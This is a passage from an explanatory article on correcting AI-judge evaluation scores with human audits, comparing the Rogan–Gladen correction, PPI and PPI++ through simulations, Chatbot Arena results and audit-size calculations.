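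In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen correction was also noticeably biased when people had labelled only 20 of 2,000 items, while PPI is unbiased for any sample size. They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. But each interval used only 41 to 49 of people's votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so the model judges seem to have added nothing useful.

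### When the audit sample is not typical

The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over PPI, which is that it still works when the audited questions are harder than the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. Suppose the evaluator audits the first model on questions it gets right only half the time. In the audit, the judge accepts 55% of the answers and people accept 50%, so PPI subtracts 5 points from 69% and gives 64% instead of 70%. PPI++ relies more on the audit and gives about 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 70%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the audit, not the share of right answers.

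Lee and colleagues favour the correction for this reason, since evaluators often reuse one audit sample. But the advantage depends on the judge erring equally often on both sets of questions, and Ballon and colleagues found that judges disagreed more on harder problems. Auditing a fresh random sample of each model's answers avoids the problem and makes PPI++ the better choice.

PPI++ doesn't guarantee a good result, however. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at three times its true size, and its interval missed the true value. The judge was so poor that the method relied almost entirely on the human labels, which covered a random third of the questions. Gemma's lead was probably larger on that third by chance.

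Corrections can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by their Chatbot Arena win rates, using 100 random splits into test and audit data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never produced the correct order, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the data used for the audit, correction reduced the share of splits with the correct order from 86% to 46%. With 40% used for the audit, correction raised it from 61% to 75%. The raw verdicts presumably did worse with the larger audit because it left less data for testing.

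### How many answers to audit

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 audited answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That number is too low for most purposes, because the judge in the example accepts 30% of wrong answers and 30% of answers overall, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50% or 70% of all answers, their formula would require roughly 880 or 540 audited answers, divided equally between right and wrong ones. An estimate from human labels alone would need about 340 labels.

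They also work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming that the judge can mark unlimited answers. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be correct more than 85% of the time. At 90%, the correction is better only for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier task.

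For PPI++ there is no such threshold. With unlimited judged answers and a large audit, the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of

θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]

This is 48% for the first model in the example and 29% for the second. It is less than 1% when Mistral Large judges Gemma's biology answers, so an evaluator would do better to spend the whole budget on human grading. Human grading alone is also better when the audit is too small to choose λ reliably, or when the budget is large enough for people to grade every answer.

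Comparing models takes larger audits than these figures suggest, because the estimated gap includes the chance error of both models' estimates. An 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap in the example requires about 220 audited answers per model with PPI++, or about 350 with human labels alone. For a 2-point gap, PPI++ requires about 5,500 per model. These numbers assume independent audits, and a paired audit on the same questions usually reduces them.

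When answers are short enough to compare directly, the evaluator can save more work by grading only the questions on which the two models differ, as when relabelling images. The graders should work out the right answers themselves, because if they rely on the key, even a careful audit only measures how well the judge reproduces the key, including its mistakes.
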